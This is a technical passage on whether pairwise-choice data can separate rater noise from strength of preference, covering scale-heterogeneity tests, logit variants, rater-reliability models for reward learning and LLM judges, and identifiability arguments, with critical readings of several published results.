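Before pooling choices from two groups of raters or two rounds of data collection, a modeller may want to know whether the groups differ in what they value or only in how noisily they choose. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed the standard test in 1993. It compares the log-likelihoods of three fits of a model with $K$ reward coefficients.

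The modeller starts by fitting the two datasets separately, each with its scale fixed at 1, and adds the log-likelihoods to get $L_{\text{sep}}$. The next fit pools the data. It uses one set of coefficients for both datasets and fixes the scale of one dataset at 1, but estimates the scale of the other. Call its log-likelihood $L_{\text{scale}}$. If the groups share the same values, the separate coefficients should be proportional to each other, and the pooled fit should be almost as good. The statistic

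$$A = 2\,(L_{\text{sep}} - L_{\text{scale}})$$

then follows a chi-squared distribution with $K - 1$ degrees of freedom, because the separate fits use $2K$ coefficients and the pooled one uses $K + 1$ parameters. If $A$ is too large, the groups differ in more than noise and the test stops. Otherwise the modeller pools the data again with equal scales, obtains $L_{\text{equal}}$, and compares $B = 2(L_{\text{scale}} - L_{\text{equal}})$ with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

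Suppose there are ten coefficients and the log-likelihoods are −2,200 for the separate fits, −2,204 with a free relative scale and −2,215 with equal scales. Then $A$ is 8, below the 5% threshold of 16.9, so there is no sign that values differ. But $B$ is 22, above its threshold of 3.84, so the noise differs.

*Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* describes the same approach for more than two datasets, fixing one scale at 1 and estimating the rest. The test often stops at $A$. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* applied it to choices from South Africa and Zimbabwe and obtained a chi-squared value of 44.47 (p < 0.01). Because preferences differed between the countries, the researchers could not test for a difference in scale and modelled each country separately.

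Another option is to let most coefficients differ between groups but hold those of one attribute equal. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research* did this for Scotland and Sweden, using the purpose of the research as the attribute because its coefficients did not differ significantly between the countries in a model with a fixed scale. This choice is circular because coefficients in a fixed-scale model are products of scale and preference. Choosing an attribute whose products look equal, and then assuming that the preferences are equal, almost guarantees that the estimated scales will be equal too.

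The original test is harder to use with reward models. A language model's reward may depend on thousands of coefficients or more, and the test's chi-squared approximation is unreliable when there are nearly as many coefficients as comparisons. The test works better on a small model with a few interpretable features, such as length and factual accuracy.

### A reward model whose scale depends on the rater

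Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fitted a reward model of this kind to human ratings of language-model responses. They build on the scale heterogeneity model of Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, in which some people's choices are more random than others' but the relative weights are the same for everyone. The reward is $\theta^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ is a list of features that a pretrained language model computes from the prompt and response. The scale depends on the rater's characteristics $x$:

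$$s(x) = \psi_0(x) + \gamma^\top \psi(x).$$

The functions $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known, and $\gamma$ is a list of coefficients to estimate. The offset $\psi_0$ has no coefficient, which fixes the unit. Without the offset, doubling $\theta$ and halving $\gamma$ would leave every probability unchanged. The offset also must not be a weighted sum of the other features, because changing $\gamma$ could then double the whole scale. A modeller could easily break this rule by combining a constant offset with indicators for every age group, since the indicators add up to 1. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the information matrix is invertible.

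Because this scale is linear, the loss is biconvex, meaning that it is convex in either list of coefficients when the other is held constant, but not necessarily in both together. In this case, it isn't convex in both. The algorithm therefore alternates between one gradient step on $\theta$ and one on $\gamma$, using the new $\theta$. (The gradients printed in the paper's algorithm omit the offset, so an implementation needs to add it back.) Liu and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The proof requires starting values close to the truth and only a weak interaction between the estimates of $\theta$ and $\gamma$.

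They also derive confidence intervals for the rewards. If the scales were known, the precision of $\theta$ would depend on an information matrix $I_{\theta\theta}$. Estimating the scales as well reduces the information to

$$\tilde I = I_{\theta\theta} - I_{\theta\gamma}\, I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}\, I_{\gamma\theta},$$

and the 95% interval for the reward of one response is $\theta^\top\phi \pm 1.96\sqrt{\phi^\top \tilde I^{-1}\phi / n}$. In simulations with three reward coefficients, the intervals for the coefficients contained the true values 95.8% of the time with 200 comparisons and 95.2% with 600. Intervals for the rewards themselves did slightly worse in small samples, with coverage as low as 91.7% at 200 comparisons, but reached about 95% at 600.

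The simulated raters were unusual because half of them had a negative scale and so usually picked the worse response. Each rater's scale was $x + x^3/2 + x^2/3$, which always has the same sign as $x$, and $x$ was drawn from a standard normal distribution. The intervals still worked, but only because the model's assumption that all of these raters shared one reward function was correct.

#### Results on PRISM

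For real data, Liu and colleagues used PRISM, for which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored responses. They turned the scores into 42,306 pairs and trained on 80% of them. The reward had 2,048 features, and the scale depended on rater characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models.

| Rater characteristic | Effect on scale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35–44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
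| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| In the United States | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they had used a language model directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

The effects are relative to a baseline group and add to the scale rather than multiplying it. Taken at face value, they suggest that older raters and those who know something about language models choose more consistently, and that fluency in English hardly matters. Choices alone do not show whether these raters are more careful or have stronger preferences.

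The intervals are suspiciously narrow. A comparison with gap $D$ carries at most $D^2/4$ units of information about an addition to the scale. The gap is about 1.5 in one example that Liu and colleagues count as a clear win. Even if all 34,000 or so training pairs had gaps that large and came from raters aged 35–44, the interval would extend about 0.014 either side of the estimate, three times as far as the published interval. The theory also treats the pairs as independent, but each rater supplied about 28 of them, often by scoring several responses to the same prompt. For a characteristic such as age, the effective sample is closer to 1,500 people than to 34,000 pairs.

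Liu and colleagues then used the reward intervals to select answers. A language model generated up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and the researchers picked the answer with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimated reward. They tested five candidate counts and four versions of the selection rule, and a separate reward model graded the results. Answers picked by the lower bound scored higher in 17 of the 20 cases. With the plain selection rule, the improvement was 0.7% to 2.2%. This supports taking uncertainty into account, but the researchers did not compare their model with a fixed-scale reward model, so the experiment does not show whether the varying scale helped.

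#### One reward function for everyone

The model has a single reward function, so it can represent a difference between raters only as a difference in scale. Suppose 70% of raters like detailed answers and 30% like short ones just as strongly, and that age separates the two groups perfectly. The model can fit all their choices by giving detail a positive reward, the majority a scale of 1 and the minority a scale of −1. Since the fit is perfect, checking predictive accuracy would not reveal a problem. But each time someone in the minority picks a short answer, that choice counts as evidence that detailed answers are better.

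Liu and colleagues describe raters with a scale of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial. Some may be, but a minority of raters with different values would look the same. An exponential scale cannot go below zero, so instead of reversing the minority's votes, it would shrink towards zero and leave them with almost no influence on the rewards.

### One noise level per rater or judge

When the same people make many comparisons, a modeller can estimate a separate scale for each person without measuring any characteristics. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each worker a competence $\beta$ between −1 and 1 and use the choice probability $\sigma(\beta D)$. A worker with a competence of 0 picks at random, and one with a negative competence tends to pick the worse item. To fix the unit, they rescale the rewards to a mean of zero and a root-mean-square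 of 1. Reversing the sign of every reward and every competence also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the modeller needs something outside the data, such as an assumption that most workers are competent, to determine which end of the ranking is the top.

Their algorithm uses a mathematical identity that turns the logistic likelihood into a quadratic one by introducing a hidden variable for each comparison. Write $d_i$ for the winner's current reward minus the loser's, and $\eta_i = \beta d_i$. The algorithm first computes the expected value of each hidden variable,

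$$\kappa_i = \frac{\tanh(\eta_i/2)}{2\eta_i},$$

which is 1/4 when $\eta_i$ is zero and smaller for lopsided pairs. It then updates each worker's competence to

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2},$$

summing over that worker's comparisons. The numerator is large when the worker's winners have much higher rewards than the losers, close to zero for someone who guesses, and negative for someone who is usually wrong. With the competences fixed, the best rewards solve a system of linear equations. The algorithm alternates these updates until they settle, then recomputes $\kappa$. The likelihood never falls, but the method may stop short of the overall best fit.

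Shejole and colleagues tested it on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces looks older, using actual ages as the truth. It ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. On 11,763 comparisons of how hard two passages are to read, it got 69.59% right, against 68.04%. CrowdBT, an older method in which unreliable workers sometimes reverse their answers, did better on the passages, at 70.02%. The new algorithm's main advantage over an earlier one for the same choice model was speed. On the faces, it took 6.6 seconds instead of 83, with almost identical accuracy. The creators of the face dataset had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, which left less room for improvement. When the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all workers, the plain model got much worse, while the models with a scale for each worker held up best.

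Estimating one scale per person takes a lot of data. The passage dataset has about 19 comparisons per worker. If a worker's true scale is 1 and every reward gap is 1, the estimate from 19 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.5, even when the rewards are known. A model that bases the scale on rater characteristics avoids this by pooling many raters, but it treats everyone with the same characteristics as equally noisy.

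#### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to compare responses, and a model can make thousands of comparisons. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, jointly estimate a positive scale for each judge and a score for each model being evaluated. They optimise the logarithm of each scale and fix the unit by making the logarithms sum to zero. They prove that this identifies all the parameters, provided the evaluated models are not all equally good. They had to exclude one judge that chose almost at random, because its estimated scale was close to zero and made the calculation unstable.

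In simulations with unequal judges, 95% intervals from this model contained the true scores about 95% of the time. Intervals from the plain Bradley–Terry model contained them less often, and their coverage fell as the number of comparisons grew, because they shrank around the wrong values.

With ten judges and data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, the judge-aware ranking of 20 models had a rank correlation of 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 for the plain model. Xu and colleagues also point out that their method moves GPT-4 from third place to first, as most people would have expected at the time. But GPT-4 scores 0.728 and the runner-up, Claude-v1, scores 0.725, with intervals of about 0.21 either side, so the difference is too small to show which should rank higher.

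They also report that their intervals are 5% narrower on average (0.264 against 0.278) and conclude that the rankings are more precise. But the two sets of scores are in different units. The judge-aware scores run from −0.58 to 0.73 and the plain ones from −0.82 to 1.11. Relative to that range, the judge-aware intervals are about 40% wider. The interval widths therefore don't support the method, and the evidence for it is its agreement with human votes and its coverage in simulations.

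#### Guessing instead of a low scale

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, model unreliable raters by giving each one a quality $q$ between 0 and 1 instead of a scale parameter. The rater makes an informed choice with probability $q$ and otherwise picks either option with equal probability. Christiano and colleagues made the same assumption, but with one fixed error rate for all raters.

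| Model | Probability of picking the better item | Accuracy when the gap is very large |
|---|---|---|
| Shejole and colleagues | $\sigma(\beta D)$, with $\beta$ from −1 to 1 | near 100%, or near 0% if $\beta$ is negative |
| Xu and colleagues | $\sigma(sD)$, with $s$ positive | near 100% |
| Aczel and colleagues | $q\,\sigma(D) + (1-q)/2$ | $(1+q)/2$ |

The algorithm estimates the probability that each choice was informed. If $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice that the rater made, this is

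$$\frac{qp}{qp + (1-q)/2}.$$

For a rater with a quality of 0.8, a choice that the model gave a 90% chance counts as 0.88 of a vote, and one that it gave a 10% chance counts as 0.44. Averaging these weights over a rater's choices gives the new quality, apart from a correction for prior beliefs, and the items' scores follow from the discounted votes. Surprising choices therefore have a limited effect. Under a scale model, by contrast, one mistake by a normally consistent rater on an easy pair is strong evidence that the pair was not easy.

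Aczel and colleagues collected judgements of compressed images from screened and unscreened raters. They resampled the data and counted how often each method picked the same best item as it did on the full dataset. On the combined data, their method did so 99% of the time, against 75% for a Bradley–Terry model that ignores rater quality. With only unscreened raters, their method did so 62% of the time and Bradley–Terry 24%. With only screened raters, both did so about 99% of the time. These percentages measure stability rather than accuracy, but the uncompressed original should rank highest, and with unscreened raters only the new method ranked it there. The improvement in stability was mostly at the top of the ranking, and the overall order was about equally stable under both methods. Some unscreened raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. The new model cannot represent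 such raters, because the least reliable rater it allows is one who guesses at random.

All three models measure reliability by agreement with a single shared ranking. This is reasonable for ages, which have a right answer, but less so for matters of taste. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested methods of filtering out unreliable annotators on subjective tasks in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, and found that these methods often remove people who simply disagree.

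### Choosing whom to ask

Estimated scales can also help decide who should judge which pair. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives each rater a separate scale for each topic, since someone may judge answers about economics more reliably than answers about jazz. The theory assumes these scales are known, but in practice they have to be estimated from earlier choices.

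The method picks the pair and the rater together, aiming to maximise the determinant of the information matrix $H$ for the reward coefficients. A larger determinant means a smaller region of uncertainty around the estimates. If $v$ is the difference in features between two responses, asking a rater with scale $s$ to compare them multiplies the determinant by

$$1 + s^2 p(1-p)\, v^\top H^{-1} v.$$

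The algorithm can therefore give each combination of pair and rater a single score. The term $v^\top H^{-1} v$ is large for pairs unlike those already in the data, and $s^2 p(1-p)$ measures how informative the rater's choice would be.

When two responses are far apart, a somewhat noisy rater reveals more about the size of the gap than a very consistent one, provided that the modeller knows how noisy the rater is. Consistency is still valuable for close pairs. For a given gap $D$, the factor $s^2 p(1-p)$ is largest when $sD$ is about 2.4, where the rater picks the better response 92% of the time. At a gap of 1, a rater with a scale of 10 provides only about a hundredth as much information as one with a scale of 2.4, because the choice is almost certain in advance and would be the same if the gap were 2.

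## Why choices alone cannot separate noise from strength of preference

A rater who chooses consistently may be careful, or may care a lot about the difference between the responses. The heteroskedastic logit separates these explanations by assuming that rewards stay fixed while noise varies. If rewards can vary too, many combinations of noise and reward fit the same choices, and collecting more choices does not narrow them down.

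### The equivalence

Sort the comparisons into contexts, such as kinds of prompt, groups of raters or times of day, and let both the rewards and the scale differ between them. In context $k$, a rater picks the first response with probability $\sigma(s_k D_k)$. Now take any positive number $c$, multiply every gap in that context by $c$, and divide the scale by $c$:

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_k}{c}\cdot c\,D_k\right) = \sigma(s_k D_k).$$

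Every choice probability stays the same, so both versions have the same likelihood on any dataset. The new gap between A and C still equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, because multiplying every score in the context by $c$ produces the new gaps.

With one context, $c$ only changes the unit of reward. With several, each context can have its own $c$, which changes the values in one context relative to those in another. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $m$ features, and the weights can differ across $K$ contexts. Choices determine the product of scale and weight for each feature in each context. This gives $Km$ products, but there are $Km$ weights and $K$ scales to find. Fixing the unit of reward removes one unknown, so the modeller can still set $K-1$ scales freely.

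This problem is extreme for reward models because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Each prompt $x$ can therefore be treated as a separate context, with rewards $c(x)\,r(x,y)$ and scale $s(x)/c(x)$. The choice of $c(x)$ doesn't affect the order of responses to a prompt, but it does affect whether improving the answer to one prompt is worth more than improving the answer to another, which no rater has compared.

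### Two readings of the same choices

In the earlier example, raters picked the better tone 88% of the time and the correct answer 73% of the time. Suppose the tone figure came from casual chat and the correctness figure from technical questions, which are hard to judge. Suppose also that raters compared tone on the technical questions and picked the better tone only 62% of the time. The three percentages correspond to log-odds of 2, 1 and 0.5.

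If better tone is worth the same everywhere, say 1, then the scale is 2 for chat and 0.5 for technical questions. Judgements on technical questions are then four times noisier, and correctness is worth 2. If noise is instead the same everywhere, with a scale of 2, then better tone on a technical question is worth only 0.25, and correctness is worth 0.5.

| Pair of technical answers | Share picking the first | Scale × gap if tone is worth the same | Scale × gap if noise is the same |
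|---|---|---|---|
| Better tone against worse tone | 62% | 0.5 × 1 | 2 × 0.25 |
| Correct against wrong | 73% | 0.5 × 2 | 2 × 0.5 |
| Correct and rude against wrong and polite | 62% | 0.5 × 1 | 2 × 0.25 |

Both readings fit exactly. The mixed pairs in the last row made it possible to estimate the scale when noise varied between pairs within one context, but they don't help when the whole context shares one scale. Both readings also make correctness worth twice as much as tone on technical questions. A ratio of two weights does not depend on the scale, a point Keane and Wasi (2016) make about consumers' willingness to pay in *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?*

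The readings lead to different conclusions about how technical questions compare with chat. Suppose a developer must choose between two language models, one with a better tone in chat and the other with more correct technical answers, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. If tone is worth the same everywhere, the improvement in correctness is worth 2 and the improvement in tone is worth 1, so the developer should choose the model with more correct answers. If noise is the same everywhere, the improvement in correctness is worth only 0.5, and the developer should choose the model with the better tone.

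A heteroskedastic logit with an indicator for technical questions assumes the first reading, because it has one weight for tone, one for correctness and a scale that can differ between technical and other questions. A model with a single scale and a separate tone weight for technical questions assumes the second. Both models have three parameters and the same likelihood, so comparing their fit cannot show which reading is right.

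### When the groups are known

Sociologists encounter the same problem when they compare groups. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) uses the example of biochemists' promotion to associate professor. Separate logit models for men and women seem to show that publishing helps men get promoted more than it helps women. *Comparing Logit & Probit Coefficients* (Williams, 2012) reproduces the estimates, some of which are below.

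| Predictor of promotion | Men | Women | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 0.0737 | 0.0340 | 0.46 |
| Duration | 1.9089 | 1.4078 | 0.74 |
| Job prestige | −0.4312 | −0.3708 | 0.86 |

The difference for articles is statistically significant, and an article by a woman seems to count for less than half as much as one by a man. But Allison warns that women may have more varied careers, in which case factors missing from the model would matter more for their promotions. Greater residual variation would shrink all of the women's coefficients, and all of them are smaller than the men's.

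Allison's remedy adds a parameter for the difference in residual variation. To estimate it, the analyst must assume that some coefficient is the same for both groups, and the conclusion depends on which one. If job prestige has the same effect for men and women, the women's scale is 0.86 of the men's, and the effect of an article is 54% as large for women as for men. If articles have the same effect, the women's scale is 0.46 of the men's, and job prestige matters almost twice as much for women as for men. Williams (2009) places Allison's model in the same broad family as the heteroskedastic logit and warns that it "should not be applied on a routine basis". Comparing coefficients directly also requires an assumption, since Hoetker notes that it is valid only if residual variation is equal, which is often false.

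A developer who fits separate reward models to experts and novices would have the same difficulty. If the novices' model puts less weight on accuracy, novices might value accuracy less or be worse at detecting it.

#### How the choice of baseline misleads

The Swait–Louviere test checks whether two groups' coefficients are proportional, as they would be if the groups differed only in noise. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, show how easily a modeller can misread the result. They used a survey in which 318 people chose between schemes to compensate for damage to marine life, and put the 68 respondents who seemed to choose at random into a separate group. The test did not reject the hypothesis that both groups had the same preferences and differed only in noise (the statistic was 8.34, below the threshold of 9.49). But the random group's estimated scale was about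 0.00000002 of the other group's. Multiplying any set of weights by a number that close to zero gives practically random choices, so the test result is no evidence that those 68 people share the majority's preferences.

The problem is harder to spot in a simulated example with two samples of 5,000 people. One sample valued four attributes at 0.5, −0.5, 2 and −2. The other chose more noisily and cared only about the last two. The test again found no difference in preferences, with a statistic of 0.02 against a threshold of 7.81. When Davis and colleagues used the more consistent sample as the baseline, all four weights were statistically significant. When they used the noisier sample, only the last two were, although the model and its fit were the same.

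The significance changes because the noisy group's weights are the baseline weights multiplied by the relative scale, and both estimates are uncertain. Davis and colleagues take the change as a sign that the noisy group does not value the first two attributes. That is true of these simulated people, but it doesn't follow from the fitted model, which makes the groups' weights proportional, so that either both groups value an attribute or neither does. The test failed because it lacked power. If the weights had been proportional, the noisy group's coefficients on the first two attributes would have been about 0.04 in size, too small to distinguish from zero with 5,000 choices.

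The baseline affected the conclusions even more in a survey of 52 Chilean fishers, who picked the most and least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing areas. The model divided the fishers into a consistent quarter and an erratic three quarters, and allowed a different scale for "most important" and "least important" choices, so any of the four combinations of group and choice type could be the baseline.

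| Baseline | Reasons with a significant coefficient, out of six |
|---|---|
| Consistent fishers, most important | 3 |
| Consistent fishers, least important | 1 |
| Erratic fishers, most important | 1 |
| Erratic fishers, least important | 0 |

A paper that reported only the first row would suggest that fishers as a whole had clear priorities. Davis and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that used such models, and none discussed how a different baseline might change the conclusions. When they re-estimated three published analyses, the interpretation changed only slightly, because the relative scales in those studies were precise. They advise researchers to report the scale and the rescaled weights for every group.

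### When nobody knows who is noisy

Often the dataset contains nothing that explains who chooses carefully. Econometricians then let people differ at random. In a mixed logit, the weights on the features come from a distribution over people, usually a normal one. The scaled multinomial logit is a much simpler alternative, in which everyone has the same weights $v$ apart from a personal multiplier:

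$$v_n = s_n v.$$

The scale $s_n$ is lognormal with mean 1, and $\tau$, the standard deviation of its logarithm, describes how much it varies. For ten features, a mixed logit with normally distributed weights needs 55 variances and covariances, which the scaled logit replaces with the single parameter $\tau$.

*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* combines the two. If $\eta_n$ is the personal deviation of rater $n$ from the average weights, the combined model is

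$$v_n = s_n v + \gamma\,\eta_n + (1-\gamma)\,s_n\eta_n.$$

The parameter $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the scale also multiplies the personal deviations. At $\gamma = 0$ it multiplies everything, as a true difference in noise would. Setting $\tau$ to zero gives the ordinary mixed logit, and removing the deviations gives the scaled logit.

Fiebig and colleagues fitted these models to ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. By the Bayesian information criterion, the generalized model was best in seven and the scaled logit in three. In a survey about genetic testing, adding the single parameter $\tau$ to a plain logit raised the log-likelihood from −3,717 to −3,223. Scale alone accounted for 40% to 71% of the possible improvement in fit for medical tests and phones, but only 13% to 23% for pizza and holidays. Fiebig and colleagues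 suggest that people differ more in noise when the choice is complex. Another explanation is that people differ more in how much they care about medical tests than in how much they care about pizza.

#### One parameter for every kind of correlation

In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose (2012) argue that such models do not measure noise. Only the product of scale and weight affects choices, so we can learn from the data only how that product varies across people.

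Suppose that people's weights on two features, $v_1$ and $v_2$, are independent and lognormal, and that an independent lognormal scale $s$ multiplies both. The logarithm of each product is $\ln s + \ln v_k$. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\ln s$ and $\omega_k^2$ is the variance of $\ln v_k$, the two logarithms have variances $\tau^2 + \omega_1^2$ and $\tau^2 + \omega_2^2$ and covariance $\tau^2$. Now suppose instead that everyone is equally noisy, but people who care about one feature also tend to care about the other. The products are again lognormal, and their logarithms have a positive covariance. If that covariance is smaller than both variances, the random-scale model fits these people perfectly with $\tau^2$ equal to the covariance, which wrongly implies that they differ in noise.

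Hess and Rose demonstrated this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, who traded travel time against cost.

| Distribution of the weights on time and cost | Log-likelihood without a random scale | Log-likelihood with a random scale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | −9,654 | −9,347 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,463 | −9,326 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,327 | −9,324 |

Adding a random scale greatly improves the fit in the first row, but this doesn't prove that people differ in noise, as earlier researchers would have concluded. Multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one also changes the shape of the distribution, and the lognormal models fit better still. In the middle row, the random scale has an estimated $\tau$ of 1.86, with a $t$-statistic of 18. The bottom row's model without a random scale fits equally well, apart from simulation error, with noise held constant.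 Adding a random scale to that model gives it more parameters than the choices can determine, and the estimated $\tau$ is indistinguishable from zero.

Attributing all the variation between people to noise can also distort the average trade-off. In a model with the same weights for everyone, people would pay an estimated 37.91 Danish kroner to save an hour. In the scaled logit, which allows people to differ only in scale, the estimate fell to 8.65 kroner.

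Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, extend the argument to models with many features. Weights can be correlated for many reasons. People who respond strongly to a rebate on an efficient appliance also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing, and anglers who care more than average about the number of fish at a site also care more about its scenery. A mixed logit with $K$ weights has $K(K-1)/2$ correlations, but the usual generalized model has one parameter for all of them. That parameter absorbs as much of the correlation as it can, whatever its cause.

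Hess and Train also define a person's scale as low if factors outside the model affect their choices strongly compared with factors inside it. This definition makes it hard to treat carelessness as a separate idea.

The survey on genetic testing supports the critique. The estimate of $\tau$ was above 1.1 when the model let people differ only in scale. It fell to 0.64 when the model also let them differ in their general inclination towards each test, and to 0.45 in the full model. If $\tau$ measured noise alone, its estimate would not depend so heavily on which other differences the model allows.

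#### The case for the scale models

Supporters of these models accept the equivalence. Fiebig and colleagues write that random weights and random scale are just different ways to specify how coefficients vary, and Keane and Wasi acknowledge that some readers may prefer to treat the generalized model as one more flexible distribution for the coefficients. They defend the model on the grounds that it fits well with few parameters.

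In one of the pizza surveys, each of 328 people made 32 choices. About 7% always chose the pizza with fresher ingredients, and about 8% always chose the cheaper one. A mixed logit with normal weights predicts almost nobody this extreme. The generalized model does predict such people, and it also fits those who seem to choose nearly at random. This helps anyone predicting individual choices, whether or not they interpret the multiplier as noise. The two models made almost identical predictions for the market as a whole. For example, both predicted that about 39% of people would pay $4 more for gourmet pizza.

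Fiebig and colleagues also tested whether the information criteria can detect a random scale. The Bayesian criterion gave the right answer in 68 of 80 simulated datasets. But whenever the simulated people all had the same scale, their weights were normally distributed. The simulations did not include people with the same scale and lognormal, correlated weights, the case that Hess and Rose found impossible to distinguish from a random scale.

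Another result counts against interpreting the multiplier as noise. A true difference in noise would multiply everything in the model, including the constants that represent a general liking for an option. Fiebig and colleagues found that the scaled logit always fitted substantially worse when the constants were scaled too, so they left them unscaled. Hess and Train object that the resulting model no longer allows for differences in scale in the usual sense.

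#### The test that remains

A pure difference in scale has one testable consequence. In the lognormal example, it makes the covariance between the logarithms of any two weights equal to $\tau^2$, so with ten features all 45 covariances must be the same. A modeller can compare a mixed logit that has this restriction with one whose covariances are unrestricted. Hess and Train add that the individual weights must have the same distribution in both models, since otherwise the comparison also tests the shape of that distribution.

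If the test rejects the restriction, people differ in more than scale. If it doesn't, there may be too little data to detect any other differences. Even a restriction that holds exactly does not show that noise varies, because the same covariances would arise if some people cared more than others about everything the model includes.

Keane and Wasi compared six models of how consumers differ in *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012) and found that none dominated. According to Hess and Train, only some of the ten datasets in that work required the full set of correlations, while a random scale alone was better for some and no correlation was better for others. In their 2016 paper, Keane and Wasi found that the generalized model did very well on survey data, but that data on real purchases required a more flexible mixture of normal distributions.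 Good results for a random scale on one dataset are therefore weak evidence that it will suit another.

### Why repeated labels from the same rater matter

The random-scale models assume that each person's scale stays the same across choices. Suppose instead that each label has a new, independent draw of $s$, so that a rater may be careful on one comparison and careless on the next. The choice probability is then $\mathbb{E}_s[\sigma(sD)]$, an average of logistic curves like the earlier one from pooling careful and hurried raters. This average is also the cumulative distribution function of a single noise term, a logistic variable divided by the random scale. Raters whose care fluctuates are therefore indistinguishable from raters whose noise always follows the same non-logistic distribution, with more frequent large errors. If a language-model training method such as MixDPO averages over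 a new scale for each comparison, its random scale likewise changes the shape of the choice curve but gives no information about differences between raters.

Fiebig and colleagues note that one choice per person identifies random weights only formally, because the likelihood is extremely flat. The likelihood becomes informative when the same people choose repeatedly. If half the raters are careful, with a scale of 2, and half are hurried, with a scale of 0.5, they pick the better response 75% of the time overall when the gap is 1. Two labels from different raters chosen at random are both right 56.5% of the time, but two labels from the same rater are both right 58.2% of the time, because a rater who is right once is more likely to be a careful one. With two labels from each of about 500 raters, the difference would be just large enough to detect.

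Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turn this into an estimator. They prove that, for a wide class of methods, anonymous labels cannot show how much the reward gap varies between raters, whereas pairs of labels from the same rater can. Let $p$ be a rater's probability of picking the first response, $J_1 = \mathbb{E}[p^2]$ the chance that a rater would pick it twice, and $J_2 = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ the chance that a rater would pick it once and then pick the other. Since $J_1 + J_2$ is the average of $p$, the variance of $p$ is $J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2$. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average gap $\bar D$ converts this into an approximate variance of the gaps:

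$$V \approx \frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar D)^2}.$$

A model trained on different pairs labelled by the same people can predict $J_1$ and $J_2$ for any one pair, so raters don't have to label the same pair twice.

The formula is accurate for the careful and hurried raters. The variance of $p$ is 0.0167, the average of scale times gap is 1.25, and the slope there is 0.173, so $V$ is about 0.56, which matches the true variance of 2 and 0.5. But 2 and 0.5 are products of scale and gap. The data would be the same if both groups had a scale of 1 and the careful raters had a gap of 2 and the hurried raters a gap of 0.5. Shirali and colleagues describe the variation as differences in preference, which is how their model defines it. Repeated labels show that raters differ and by how much, but they do not show whether the consistent raters care more or make fewer mistakes, because the equivalence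 applies to each rater separately.

Noise can also affect a pooled ranking when all raters are equally noisy. In another example from the same paper, two equally common types of rater value three responses as follows.

| Response | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If raters compare all pairs equally often, DPO ranks response 1 above response 2 when everyone's temperature is 1, but below it when everyone's temperature is 2. At the lower temperature, type B's strong preference for response 2 counts for too little, as does the preference of the outvoted 30% in the example from Aouad and colleagues. A common temperature can therefore be treated as a choice of units only if raters have the same values.

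### The general form of the problem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, prove the much broader result that an observer who sees only a person's behavior, and assumes nothing about how people choose, cannot rule out any reward function. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behavior. For every reward function, some planner produces the observed behavior, because a planner can ignore the rewards and simply output that behavior.

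Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wanted to do exactly what they did. Another is that they always do the worst possible thing and wanted the opposite. A third is that they want nothing and just behave that way. Each takes hardly any more description than the behavior itself, while a realistic account of human values and mistakes is probably much longer.

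The Bradley–Terry model avoids most of this ambiguity by allowing only one kind of planner, the logistic curve with a positive scale. This excludes a perverse rater, who would need a negative scale, and means that a rater who wants nothing can explain only choices that split evenly. One positive number per context remains free, and fixing it requires a further assumption or a different kind of evidence, such as response times. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a person's values and what counts as a mistake. Examples include assuming that a polite answer is worth as much on a technical question as in casual chat, or that raters are equally noisy in both.

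## Data that help separate noise from preference, and what they show

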